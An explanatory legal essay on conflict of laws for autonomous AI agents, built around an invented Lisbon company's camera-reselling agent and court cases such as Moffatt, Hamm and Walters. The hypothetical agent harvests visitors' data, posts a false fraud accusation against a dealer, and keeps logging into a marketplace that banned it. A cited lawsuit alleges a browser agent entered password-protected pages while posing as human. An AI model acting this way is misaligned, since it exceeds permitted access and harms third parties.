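# Which jurisdiction governs an autonomous AI agent acting across borders

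## The questions to answer when an AI agent acts in several countries

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and accounts, without a person approving each step. Some agents finish in minutes, but others can work for months, and nothing in the technology stops them if the person who started them moves abroad, dies or loses the password. An agent that buys, sells, writes and collects data online will often affect people in several countries. When it harms one of them, somebody has to work out which country's law applies.

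No treaty settles which jurisdiction governs an AI agent acting across borders, so lawyers have to work from rules that states wrote for people, companies and websites. Most of these rules belong to private international law, also known as conflict of laws, which allocates private disputes among countries. These rules do not pick one governing jurisdiction, so there are four questions to answer, and the answers can differ for the same agent: which court may hear the case, which country's law decides it, which states may regulate or prosecute, and who can enforce the result.

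### What a long-running agent is made of

A small program on a server runs the AI model at intervals, giving it the goal, notes on earlier work and any new messages. The model chooses the next action. The program carries it out through a browser, an email account or a payment account, stores the result and repeats the process. OpenClaw, a personal agent, works roughly this way. It runs on a schedule, keeps a memory between sessions and sends messages through WhatsApp and Slack. The loop can continue without its owner present as long as the server is paid for and the passwords work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for agents, predicts that agents will run for longer, act more independently and be less closely watched by the people they work for.

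An agent's run is the whole period in which it works on a task, from launch to final stop. The deployer is the person or company that sets the agent running for its own purposes. The developer is the company that makes the AI model or the agent software, and the host is the company whose servers the agent runs on. The agent's actions also affect other people, such as buyers, competitors and visitors to a website. All of these parties can be in different countries. The computing may also be split between countries, because many agent programs run on one company's server and send each request to a model in a data centre somewhere else.

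### The camera agent

In this invented case, Ana owns a one-person company in Lisbon. The company starts an agent on a rented server in Virginia to buy and resell used cameras. Over 14 months the agent makes 900 sales: 400 to buyers in Germany, 300 to buyers in California and 200 to buyers in Ontario.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 (month 1) | The company starts the agent |
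| November 2025 (month 3) | The agent begins collecting the browsing data of visitors from California |
| January 2026 (month 5) | The agent posts a false accusation of fraud against a dealer in Munich; the post stays online |
| March 2026 (month 7) | An English marketplace bans the agent in writing; the agent keeps logging in |
| May 2026 (month 9) | Ana dissolves the company and moves to Brazil |
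| 31 October 2026 (end of month 14) | The prepaid server rental runs out |

The deployer here is the company, even though Ana owns all of it. From May 2026 the camera agent therefore has an absent deployer, meaning one that has left, died, dissolved or lost access, or that nobody can identify, while the agent still acts. The agent keeps trading for at least five months without a deployer present. None of the events in the table depends on where the agent's developer is based.

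*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder whose agents research a market, build a product demo and prepare slides for investors. It asks whether the market-research agent complied with the terms of the websites it scraped, and how hard it would be to hold the founder liable if the agent did not.

### Four questions about one run

The Munich dealer wants the accusation removed and money for the harm to its business. It first needs a court with the power to hear a case against this particular defendant, which is called court jurisdiction. Munich and Lisbon are the obvious candidates, and both may be open to the dealer. The forum is the place whose court receives the claim. It can be a country or a part of one with its own courts, such as California, Virginia or Ontario.

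Finding the applicable rules on jurisdiction takes several steps, which *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) sets out for a court in the EU. If the dispute is international, the question is whether EU rules apply or the competent court is outside the EU. If EU rules apply, the next step is to choose between the general regulation on jurisdiction (Brussels I) and special EU procedures. The last step is to identify the specific court, which some EU provisions leave to national law.

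A court that can hear a case may still have to decide it under another country's law. For example, if a buyer in Ontario receives a broken camera and sues in Lisbon, the Portuguese judge may have to apply the law of Ontario. The law that governs a claim, called the applicable law, depends on the connecting factor, which is the fact that ties the dispute to a country, such as a party's home or the place of damage. A single run of an AI agent can easily involve several applicable laws, because a sale, an accusation and the collection of data fall under different rules with different connecting factors.

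A judge in Lisbon can apply foreign contract law, but regulators and prosecutors enforce their own state's law. In public and criminal law, the question is therefore how far a state's rules extend to conduct or people abroad, known as regulatory reach. Authorities in California and Portugal may both claim jurisdiction over the browsing data, California because the visitors were there and Portugal because the company was. They may also be looking for different things. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU regulates an AI system as a product, with checks before it reaches the market, whereas the United States mostly acts against conduct after it has happened. The same paper notes that, within the United States, an agent that sorts people's legal problems faces restrictions on practising law that vary across all 51 jurisdictions.

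A state can normally enforce a judgment or order only on its own territory. A Munich judgment can shut down a server in Virginia or take money from a bank account in Brazil only if an authority there agrees to help. Svantesson notes in *AI and Private International Law* that states readily claim broad jurisdiction over online conduct but are reluctant to recognise and enforce one another's judgments. He expects AI rules to follow the same path as data privacy rules, where lawmakers argued about the substance first and noticed the weak enforcement abroad much later.

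The first problem, before any judgment, is finding out who is behind an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which designs an identity system for agents in China, acknowledges that these identities would not carry over to the European system, just as a Chinese identity card is not a travel document. Countries have no agreements on recognising each other's agent identities. The paper also argues that a state with a strong rule of law must refuse tracing requests from a state without it, unless equivalent due process is in place. If that is right, authorities in one country will be unable to identify some deployers in another, even where both countries keep good registers.

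### What the international bodies have decided

Two organisations would be the natural choices to draft a common rule. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) drafts treaties on courts and applicable law. The work of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) includes drafting model laws that states can copy into their own statutes. Neither has begun drafting a rule on court jurisdiction or applicable law for AI agents.

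HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (January 2026), a paper by its secretariat, is the closest thing to an official list of the gaps. The secretariat starts from UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which recognises contracts that automated systems form and perform, and attributes a system's actions to a person or company. It then asks where the parties to such a contract are located, if they can be located at all, and which connecting factors should count when the contract has no clause choosing a court or a law. It also questions how useful the traditional ideas of contract formation and performance still are when the whole transaction is automated and intangible.

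The EU's recent laws also leave gaps. The secretariat names the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, and model rules on consumers' digital assistants from the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers. These texts do not settle how existing conflict-of-laws rules apply to disputes about AI, what happens to automated contracts that span countries with different regulations, or how far mandatory consumer protection limits the parties' freedom to choose a law.

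After this list, the secretariat proposed only further monitoring, and HCCH's governing council agreed at its meeting of 3 to 6 March 2026. According to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026), the secretariat will keep monitoring AI and automated contracting, "subject to available resources", and report in 2027. The council will then decide whether to go further, possibly towards a legal framework. According to the January paper, expert groups on central bank digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens take priority.

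The council also put off until 2027 deciding whether to advance a draft convention on parallel proceedings and related actions, which deals with connected lawsuits in different countries' courts. A run like the camera agent's could well produce such lawsuits, although the project is not about AI.

UNCITRAL met from 29 June to 10 July 2026. Its agenda paper, *Work programme of the Commission* (2026), contained one new proposal on automated contracting, an invitation from the European Law Institute to write model contractual terms together. The Commission accepted and told its secretariat to cooperate with the institute, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), by observers from the International and Comparative Law Research Center (ICLRC). The Commission also postponed work on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which members run through code on a shared digital ledger, until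 it has finished other digital projects. It scheduled a joint session with HCCH for November 2026 on digital platforms, digital payments and digital assets as collateral, but not on AI agents.

Model terms could help two businesses whose agents trade with each other, especially if the terms come to include a choice of court and law. They would not help the Munich dealer, who never had a contract with Ana's company. Only national and EU rules apply to claims like the dealer's, and the earliest HCCH might decide to start work on something more is 2027.

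### The places that could count

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists five places whose law might govern an agent: where the AI system operates, where its servers are, where its developer is based, where its deployer or user is based, and where the people its actions affect or are likely to affect are located. The paper is about building AI systems that follow the law, so the question of whose law an agent should obey comes up before the agent acts. A court faces much the same question afterwards, when someone brings a claim.

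The list does not easily identify a single jurisdiction for the camera agent. The server is in Virginia, but the people affected are in Germany, California, Ontario and England. Ana, the deployer, was in Portugal only until May 2026, and she arrived in Brazil after everything that the dealer, the marketplace and the Californian visitors first complained about. One could say the agent "operates" in Virginia, where the program runs, in England, where the marketplace it keeps entering is located, or in every place it sells to.

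Applying the law of the deployer's home jurisdiction conveniently gives one answer for the whole run, but the deployer chooses that jurisdiction and can leave it. The server's location is an even weaker guide to whose law should decide a claim, because a customer can rent a server almost anywhere, though it matters a great deal to anyone who wants the machine switched off. Applying the law of the place where people are affected favors victims most, but it exposes a small company to the law of every place its agent reaches.

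Kolt and colleagues also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice. They suggest that an agent might work out the relevant law as it goes, using location data, information about its user or deployer, and contracts that name a jurisdiction. They want tests of whether agents get this right. But a judge in Munich would apply the forum's own rules whatever the agent concluded, even if it had passed every test.

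### Whether AI changes the problem

Svantesson thinks AI adds little to the difficulties that private international law already had with the internet. He lists six and writes that all of them apply equally to AI. Lawyers disagree about which connecting factors should count. Claims of jurisdiction affect countries they were not meant to affect. Some claims overlap, while some situations fall under no country's law. States cooperate poorly, and nobody has settled what intermediaries such as platforms should have to do. The legal issues become more familiar as an AI system's output comes to resemble a person's.

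One example is an Italian company that trains an AI model on servers in the United States and Singapore, with staff in India and Nigeria. Choosing a single place of training is artificial, but courts have faced the same difficulty with defamation on the internet. In *Law Applicable to International AI Torts, A Note on a Forthcoming Contribution*, Pinheiro (2026) argues that existing EU instruments, along with national rules that point the same way, cover most choice-of-law issues for torts, the civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The law scholar von Hein analyses the European Parliament's draft regulation on civil liability for AI, which would have introduced new conflict-of-laws rules for AI alone but never became law.

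Others think AI poses a new problem for the law. *The legal fact as a "non-place"* (2026), a blog essay on international law, argues that AI splits up the event that the law has to locate. Training may happen in one state and deployment in another, on private infrastructure, with effects in many states at once, so no single actor produces the event at a given moment. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* raises a different concern, that tort law traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and harm, while agents can produce results that no individual programmed or anticipated.

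The point about dispersal is the less convincing of the two. Twenty-five years ago, a news website could have its writer, server and readers in three different countries, and courts found ways to deal with that, though somewhat messy ones. Most of what the camera agent does is also familiar. Ana could have sold the cameras, posted the accusation and ignored the ban herself, and existing rules would have applied to each.

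Intent is harder, because where an agent acts depends less on a person's choice. Some of the old rules rely on that choice. They ask about targeting, meaning whether conduct was directed at a particular place or people there could merely notice it. A shopkeeper who advertises in German and ships to Germany has chosen the German market. If Ana's company told its agent only to buy and resell used cameras, the agent found Germany and no person picked it. A court could reasonably reply that the company took the money from German sales and could have looked at the addresses, so its knowledge can stand in for a choice. That reply works as long as somebody is in a position to look. After May 2026 it is much weaker, and Svantesson's comparison with the earlier internet fits badly, though he does allow that AI can make it harder to identify whom to sue and mentions DAOs as a case.

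HCCH's secretariat finds that traditional connecting factors are also hard to apply to DAOs. It mentions three substitutes: the location of the core developers, a choice of law written into the code, and the place most closely connected with the organisation's activities. The last would suit the camera agent best, but a judge would still have to weigh 400 German sales against a Lisbon company and a server in Virginia.

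### The order of the steps

The four questions cannot come first, because each of them assumes a defendant, an act and a place. A lawyer with the camera agent's file would take the work in this order:

1. Decide whose acts the agent's acts are. Lawyers call this attribution, and a claimant with nobody to attribute the acts to has no defendant.
2. Decide how many acts there are. The accusation that stays online might be one continuing act, meaning a single wrong that lasts over a period, or a finished act with lasting effects. The 900 sales look more like a series.
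3. Decide where each act took place, since many connecting factors depend on it.
4. Test whether a given court may hear the case against that defendant.
5. Find the applicable law for each private claim.
6. Work out which regulators and prosecutors may act under their own law.
7. Decide who answers for the period after the deployer has gone.
8. Sue, serve the papers and get the agent stopped, in a place where some authority can actually do it.

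## Deciding whose acts the agent's acts are

A court can order a person to pay money, take down a post or hand over records. A company legally counts as a person here, but an AI agent does not. O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the law currently imposes duties only on persons, so telling an AI to follow the law is a bit like telling cows or rocks to follow it. The Munich dealer therefore has to name somebody other than the agent and explain why that person is responsible for what the agent posted. The choice also affects which courts can hear the case, because jurisdiction depends partly on where the defendant is based.

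Attributing an agent's act to a person does not by itself make that person liable for it. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with its Model Law on Automated Contracting leaves liability to other law. If the agent sells a broken camera to a buyer in Ontario, attribution makes it the company's sale, and contract law determines whether the company must refund the money.

The rules on attribution belong to national law, but the choice of national law comes several steps later, so the reasoning is circular. In practice, a lawyer can try each law that might apply and see whether they all attribute the agent's acts to the same person. For the camera agent they mostly do, at least until Ana dissolves her company.

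### Sales and other contracts

American law has had a rule for contracts made by software since about 2000. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute in force in nearly every US state, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule. According to *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), under these statutes the decision to deploy a system for transactions supplies the intention that contract law requires. This fits with older contract law, which has long relied on what people's words and conduct reasonably convey. American courts have, for example, enforced a contract against a man who said he had only been joking when he sold his farm.

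The E-SIGN Act, however, requires the electronic agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie reads this as leaving courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. The Act makes clear that an agent's contract can bind someone, but it does not fully settle who is bound.

Article 7 of the Model Law applies any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, it attributes the system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution. UNCITRAL's guide suggests identifying the person with the strongest link to the action by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited, as well as the nature of the contract and usual trade practice. That person need not have known about the individual operation.

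The agent's acts should be attributed to Ana's company because it started the agent, set the goal and kept the proceeds of the sales. The developer and the host made the sales possible, but neither used the agent to sell cameras.

Suppose the agent had listed a €900 camera for €9. Under Article 7, it would still be the company's offer. Article 8, which is optional for states adopting the Model Law, would stop the buyer from relying on the offer if the company could not reasonably have expected the price and the buyer knew or should have known that the company did not expect it. A collector who bought the camera for €9 probably could not hold the company to the sale, but a buyer who paid €700 probably could.

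Even where a state has enacted it, the Model Law covers only the formation and performance of contracts. Most traders are also far from having agreed procedures. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for businesses, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft, which does not cover sales to consumers.

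Knowledge is harder to attribute than action. If the English marketplace's written ban went to an inbox that only the agent read, it is unclear whether the company knew about it. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on a user's state of mind. One suggestion was to infer that state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. They left the rule out, so judges will have to find the relevant factors case by case. A court would have no text to rely on, but it would have good reason to hold the company to the notice, since a business that gives out an address for complaints and arranges for nobody to read them should not gain from that.

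### Harm to people who have no contract

The best-known early case is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this. When he claimed the difference, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

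The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, this required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance by Moffatt and a resulting loss. The airline was negligent because it did not take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88.

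Lawyers have cited *Moffatt* far more often than its weight deserves, given that it comes from a low-level tribunal for small disputes. In an exchange among academic lawyers, Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, noted that an employee had represented the airline, and Steve Hedley thought the analysis rather superficial. The reasoning also fits the camera agent poorly, because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, whereas the camera agent writes on other people's sites.

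A German ruling of 12 May 2026 is more useful. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments, told a visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were doctors but did not have that qualification. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law, and the company argued that no human decision lay behind the chatbot's answers because it worked autonomously. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the company's own conduct, even though nobody could trace how the chatbot had produced a particular answer. According to the law firm Härting's summary, the test is whether the person behind the system is responsible for the tool and can sufficiently influence it. The company had shown its influence by fixing the chatbot after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

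The ruling is not final, because the Hamm court has permitted an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June, but it suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots say.

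The Hamm test carries over to an agent that acts elsewhere on the internet, because it depends on influence, not on who owns the website. In January 2026, Ana's company could have told the agent never to make public claims about other dealers. It could also have read the post and ordered its removal. The accusation would therefore count as the company's own statement if German law applied and other courts followed Hamm. After May, when nobody is left to change the instructions, the influence part of the test becomes much harder to meet.

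In a case with facts close to the dealer's, the Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers through its AI-generated search summaries, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*. False factual claims about a company infringe its personality rights under German law, and TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that this entitles the company to an injunction. Google had both built the system and published its output, whereas in the camera agent's case the developer built the system and Ana's company published its output.

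Attributing an agent's act to someone can be insufficient for damages, because many claims also require fault. In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a man sued over false statements about him in ChatGPT's output and lost. According to the law firm Benesch, the court decided that warnings to users meant the output could not carry a defamatory meaning, and that OpenAI had not been even ordinarily negligent. Warnings would help the camera agent's developer less, since people who read an agent's post on somebody else's site may never see them. A lack of negligence could still defeat a claim against the developer, or against a deployer who had set sensible limits and checked the results.

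Someone harmed by an agent can sue its developer under product liability law. The claimant must show that the agent is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the claimant need not prove carelessness. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which largely ruled out strict liability. Gervais and Nay see this changing in cases such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a court analysed a chatbot's design much as it would a product's.

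Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law needs only modest adjustment. He thinks AI agents largely resemble traditional products, but are harder to deal with when a system is very complex or opaque, or when its benefits go mostly to people other than those who pay for it. Courts already deal with uncertain causation in medical cases, where nobody can be sure that the right treatment would have saved the patient. He would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In the United States, a manufacturer is liable for such defects however careful it was, whereas a claim about bad design usually involves comparing the product with a safer alternative.

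The argument is persuasive for injuries but is little help to the camera agent's victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software but compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The Munich dealer has lost reputation and trade, so its realistic claims are for defamation, unfair competition or negligence.

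### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has addressed the kind of argument Air Canada made by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not assert that it caused the harm autonomously.

The section expressly allows a defendant to raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. The defendant may also present evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity, which lets a court divide responsibility among several parties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) records that in June 2025 the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an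 AI system had behaved. Amendments in September clarified what defendants could still present, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

AB 316 only rules out a defense, so the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim. If a Californian visitor sues over the browsing data, the company cannot argue that the agent collected it on its own initiative, but it can still argue that the visitor suffered no harm, that the harm had another cause, or that the developer was partly at fault. The developer can likewise argue that the company was partly at fault.

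The practical change may be small, since the committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with the barred argument. A company that only rents out a server may still be able to use the autonomy defence, because it has not developed or modified the AI and may not have "used" it. But it probably does not need that defence, because it can say it had nothing to do with the collection.

### Whether agency law applies

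In ordinary speech, the camera agent is an agent of Ana's company. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat it as one, since a company that hired human writers would be liable for their mistakes. Agency law governs people who act for others, and it binds the principal, the person they act for, to deals within the agent's authority. That authority can be actual, if the principal granted it, or apparent, if the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe in it. Under the related doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

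Software does not fit the legal definition of an agent because it cannot consent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) stresses that legal agency comes from an agreement in which the principal asks the agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. A longer article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025), says that applying agency law directly is not the best way to understand or manage AI agents. It draws on agency law for a list of harms to avoid, such as agents exceeding their authority, and suggests engineering solutions. These include controlling what an agent can do through APIs, the interfaces by which programs send each other requests, and training AI models to respect duties of loyalty. This advice is sensible for developers, but it gives a judge little help after something has gone wrong.

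*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) also uses agency law as an "analytic lens" rather than applying it. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law. That consensus rests on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, and Kolt notes that the Restatement cites a single article for the point. Some scholars reject the Restatement's view. Kolt suggests that the two sides might be reconciled if agency were a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying the doctrine to more autonomous systems. He quotes Simon Chesterman, who holds nearly the opposite view, that agency stops being useful where speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

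Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that people could escape liability by using AI agents, because much of the law makes liability depend on intention and today's agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. They propose applying objective standards of behaviour, such as reasonable care, and keeping the focus on the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use the systems.

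Gervais and Nay are the most willing to use agency law as it stands. They treat intention as a legal tool for allocating responsibility, and courts already infer it from conduct or impute it to companies, which have no minds. On their view, the law could regard an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. It could then attribute that conduct to a human or company through agency, vicarious liability and the rules on electronic contracts, without needing to give the agent legal status.

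The disagreement matters most when an agent strays from its task. Nobody told the camera agent to accuse anyone of fraud. If the agent were treated like an employee, the company could argue that the accusation fell outside the scope of the job. That argument is much weaker if the agent is an instrument, as the Hamm court held, because liability then depends only on whether the company operated the agent and could influence it. Vicarious liability also normally makes one person answer for a wrong that another has committed, and an AI agent with no legal duties cannot commit one. Gervais and Nay's approach would require courts to pretend that it can. Treating the post as the company's own conduct avoids this problem and seems the better solution, with Ayres and Balkin's objective standards applied to claims that require fault.

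### Making the agent a legal person

A more radical solution would let the dealer sue the agent itself. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in a 2017 resolution. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) revives it in another form, arguing that billions of agents will merge, split and dissolve until nobody can tell which one did the harm. Corporate law solved a similar problem by giving large enterprises a registered name and identifiable assets. Registration is attractive for cross-border cases because it would normally give the agent a home jurisdiction whose courts could hear the claim.

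Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An agent may have no such person. Registration would tell the dealer where to send the claim, but somebody would still have to read it, and there would have to be money to pay it. The objection is strongest when the deployer has gone, which is when the dealer would most want another defendant.

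There may already be a partial solution to this. Gervais and Nay argue that the law of several US states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company would then be the legal person, with a state of registration. That does not help in Ana's case, because her company ran the agent, not the other way round.

### Choosing a defendant and opening a court

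Nearly all the theories above trace the agent's acts to a human or a company, but they do not identify which one. The law firm Jones Walker, discussing Gervais and Nay's paper, lists developers, deployers, integrators and users as candidates. A user, unlike a deployer, gives instructions to an agent that another company runs, as a shopper does with a retailer's assistant. The camera agent has no separate user, because Ana gave it instructions on her company's behalf.

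| Possible defendant | What the claimant would need to show | Home of the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer, Ana's company | The act counts as the company's own, or the company was careless in instructing or supervising the agent | Lisbon |
| The developer | A defect, or careless design or warnings, caused the harm | Wherever it is based |
| The host | It took part, or knew of the wrong and failed to act when it had a duty to | Its own seat, which need not be in Virginia |
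| Ana personally | She ordered, approved or took part in the act | Portugal, until May 2026 |

A claimant can usually sue in the defendant's home courts, and sometimes in other places connected with the dispute, so adding a defendant can add a country where the claimant can sue. If the camera agent's developer were based in California, the dealer could sue it there without showing that Ana's company had any connection with the state. But the dealer would have to prove a case about the developer's own conduct, and *Walters* suggests that this can be difficult.

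One large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent in an American federal court, according to Baker McKenzie. The agent allegedly entered password-protected pages through customers' accounts and disguised itself as a human visitor. The court issued a preliminary injunction and rejected, at that stage, the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter a site. The injunction is on hold pending an appeal. Suing the developer made sense because it could change the product for everyone, while suing customers would have required a separate case for each. The English marketplace is dealing with only one unwanted agent, so the company that launched it is the more natural target.

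The deployer is usually the easiest party to connect with the act, but it may also be the poorest and the quickest to disappear. A developer is likely to have more money and a fixed address, but it is only remotely connected with a false accusation about a camera dealer. Lawyers will be tempted to sue both. If Ana's company has to pay the dealer, it may have its own claim against the developer, and the Model Law does not affect such claims where they arise from contracts. The terms of service between the company and the developer may well name the court that hears the claim.

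While the company exists, it is the best defendant for the dealer, the English marketplace, the Californian visitors and the buyers to sue, because it ran the agent for its own profit and could have changed the instructions at any time. Ana is legally separate from the company, so owning it does not by itself make her liable for its debts. To hold her liable for the accusation, the dealer would need evidence that she approved it, such as a message in the agent's logs, and has good reason to secure those logs before the server rental runs out.

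## Deciding whether a long run is one continuing act or many

Once a claimant has chosen Ana's company as the defendant, they have to identify what the company did and when. "It ran an agent for 14 months" is too vague for most legal purposes. The time limit for suing starts on a particular date, new statutes apply from a particular date, and a court needs to know whether it is dealing with one wrong or several hundred.

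Courts have barely begun to consider whether an AI agent's long run is one continuing act or many. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, noted that there was little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents. The useful tests come from older disputes about draft registration, cannabis smuggling, workplace harassment and an old newspaper.

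### Lasting acts and lasting effects

A continuing act is easy to confuse with a finished act whose effects last. The clearest statement of the difference is in Article 14 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), prepared by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A breach without a continuing character occurs when the state performs the act, "even if its effects continue". Torture, for example, ends when the torturer stops, although the victim may be in pain for decades. A continuing breach lasts for as long as the act goes on and still conflicts with the state's obligation, as when a state holds hostages until they go free.

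The articles concern wrongs by states, so nobody could sue Ana's company under them, but American employment law draws much the same line. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court recalled a case in which a college denied a professor tenure and gave him a final one-year contract. He argued that the discrimination continued until his job ended. The Court had disagreed, because the college made its decision when it refused tenure, and the loss of the job only followed from that decision.

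Sometimes a defendant commits the same wrong repeatedly, so it is neither continuing nor finished. If an employer pays a Black worker less than a white worker in a similar position, each week's paycheck is a separate wrong, even though the same salary scale produces all of them.

The camera agent's 900 sales are a series of this kind. Its collection of browsing data could be a series or one continuing act. The accusation against the Munich dealer is the hardest to classify, because the agent wrote it once and people can still read it.

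### What depends on the count

How a run is classified most obviously affects the limitation period, the time within which a claimant must sue or a prosecutor must bring charges. For a finished act, the period usually starts at once. In a series, each act has its own period. For a continuing act, the period usually does not start until the act ends, so a claim can remain open for years.

Whether a run counts as one act or many can also decide which version of a law applies. California's ban on blaming the AI came into force on 1 January 2026, when the camera agent had already been collecting data from Californian visitors for about two months. If each collection is a separate act, the new rule clearly covers those made from that date on, and only the earlier ones raise the question of retroactivity. If the collection is one continuing act, a visitor could argue that the new rule covers all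 of it. The company would reply that a legislature does not normally change the rules for conduct that has already happened.

Treating conduct as one continuing act can also give more countries jurisdiction over it. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Doot* (1973), the defendants had agreed in Belgium or Morocco to move cannabis from Morocco to the United States through England. Their lawyers argued that English courts could not try them for conspiracy because they had formed it abroad. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the argument. Viscount Dilhorne, one of the judges, accepted that the crime was complete once the defendants had agreed, but held that it continued for as long as at least two of them meant to carry out the plan. What they did in England showed that the conspiracy existed there too.

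Other English decisions support the same conclusion. Under *Secretary of State for Trade v Markus* (1976), if the last element of an offence is a continuing or complex act, English courts can try the case when any part of that act occurs in England and Wales. According to LCCSA's *R v Jamshid Hashemi Naini* (1999), a short case note, the Court of Appeal later allowed trials in England for conspiracies to do something there, even if nobody had yet done anything in the country. Treating a run as one continuing act therefore tends to connect it to more countries without ending its existing connections, such as one with Lisbon.

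*Doot* fits the camera agent badly, though, because a conspiracy needs two people and an AI agent is not a person. If Ana and a business partner had agreed to use the agent to cheat English buyers, the case would apply to them, with the agent as their tool. Even then, the conspiracy could end before the run does. In English law, a conspiracy lasts until the participants complete the plan, abandon it or can no longer carry it out. If the partners abandoned the plan but forgot about the server, the agent could keep running after the conspiracy had ended.

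Finally, the classification affects repeat lawsuits. In many legal systems, a claimant with a final judgment on one wrong cannot sue again for more money over the same wrong, but can sue over a new one. The dealer might therefore want the accusation to count as one continuing act when the deadline is close, and as a series of acts when seeking damages a second time. Ana's company would want the opposite each time. Even if the run counted as one act, the claims of different victims would remain separate. The 400 German buyers would still have their own contracts and losses, and would need a class action or something similar to sue together.

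### When courts find a continuing act

Courts are wary of treating conduct as one continuing act because doing so weakens time limits. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Robert Toussie, who had to register for military service within five days of his 18th birthday in June 1959 and never did. Prosecutors charged him in May 1967, although the limitation period was five years. The government argued that he had committed the offence every day he did not register, and it could rely on a regulation stating that the duty continued at all times.

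The Court reversed his conviction. It held that an offence is continuing only if the statute's explicit wording compels that reading, or if the nature of the crime means Congress "must assuredly have intended" it. The government's interpretation would have stretched a five-year limit to 13 years. The Court distinguished conspiracy, in which each day's acts renew the threat of harm, and a statute that punished foreign sailors who wilfully "remained" in the country after their permits expired. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statute of Limitations for Continuing Offenses*, an archived manual for prosecutors, also lists possession of contraband and escape from federal custody as continuing offences.

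*Toussie* is a criminal case, and criminal courts have a particular reason to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour. But the Court was also cautious in *Morgan*, a civil case. Abner Morgan complained that Amtrak, the American passenger railway, had discriminated against him for over four years because he was Black. He had 300 days to file a complaint about each unlawful practice. A lower court had let him rely on older incidents that were "sufficiently related" to recent ones. The Supreme Court rejected this for discrete acts, such as firing someone or refusing a promotion, and held that each act starts its own 300-day period, however closely it is related to the others.

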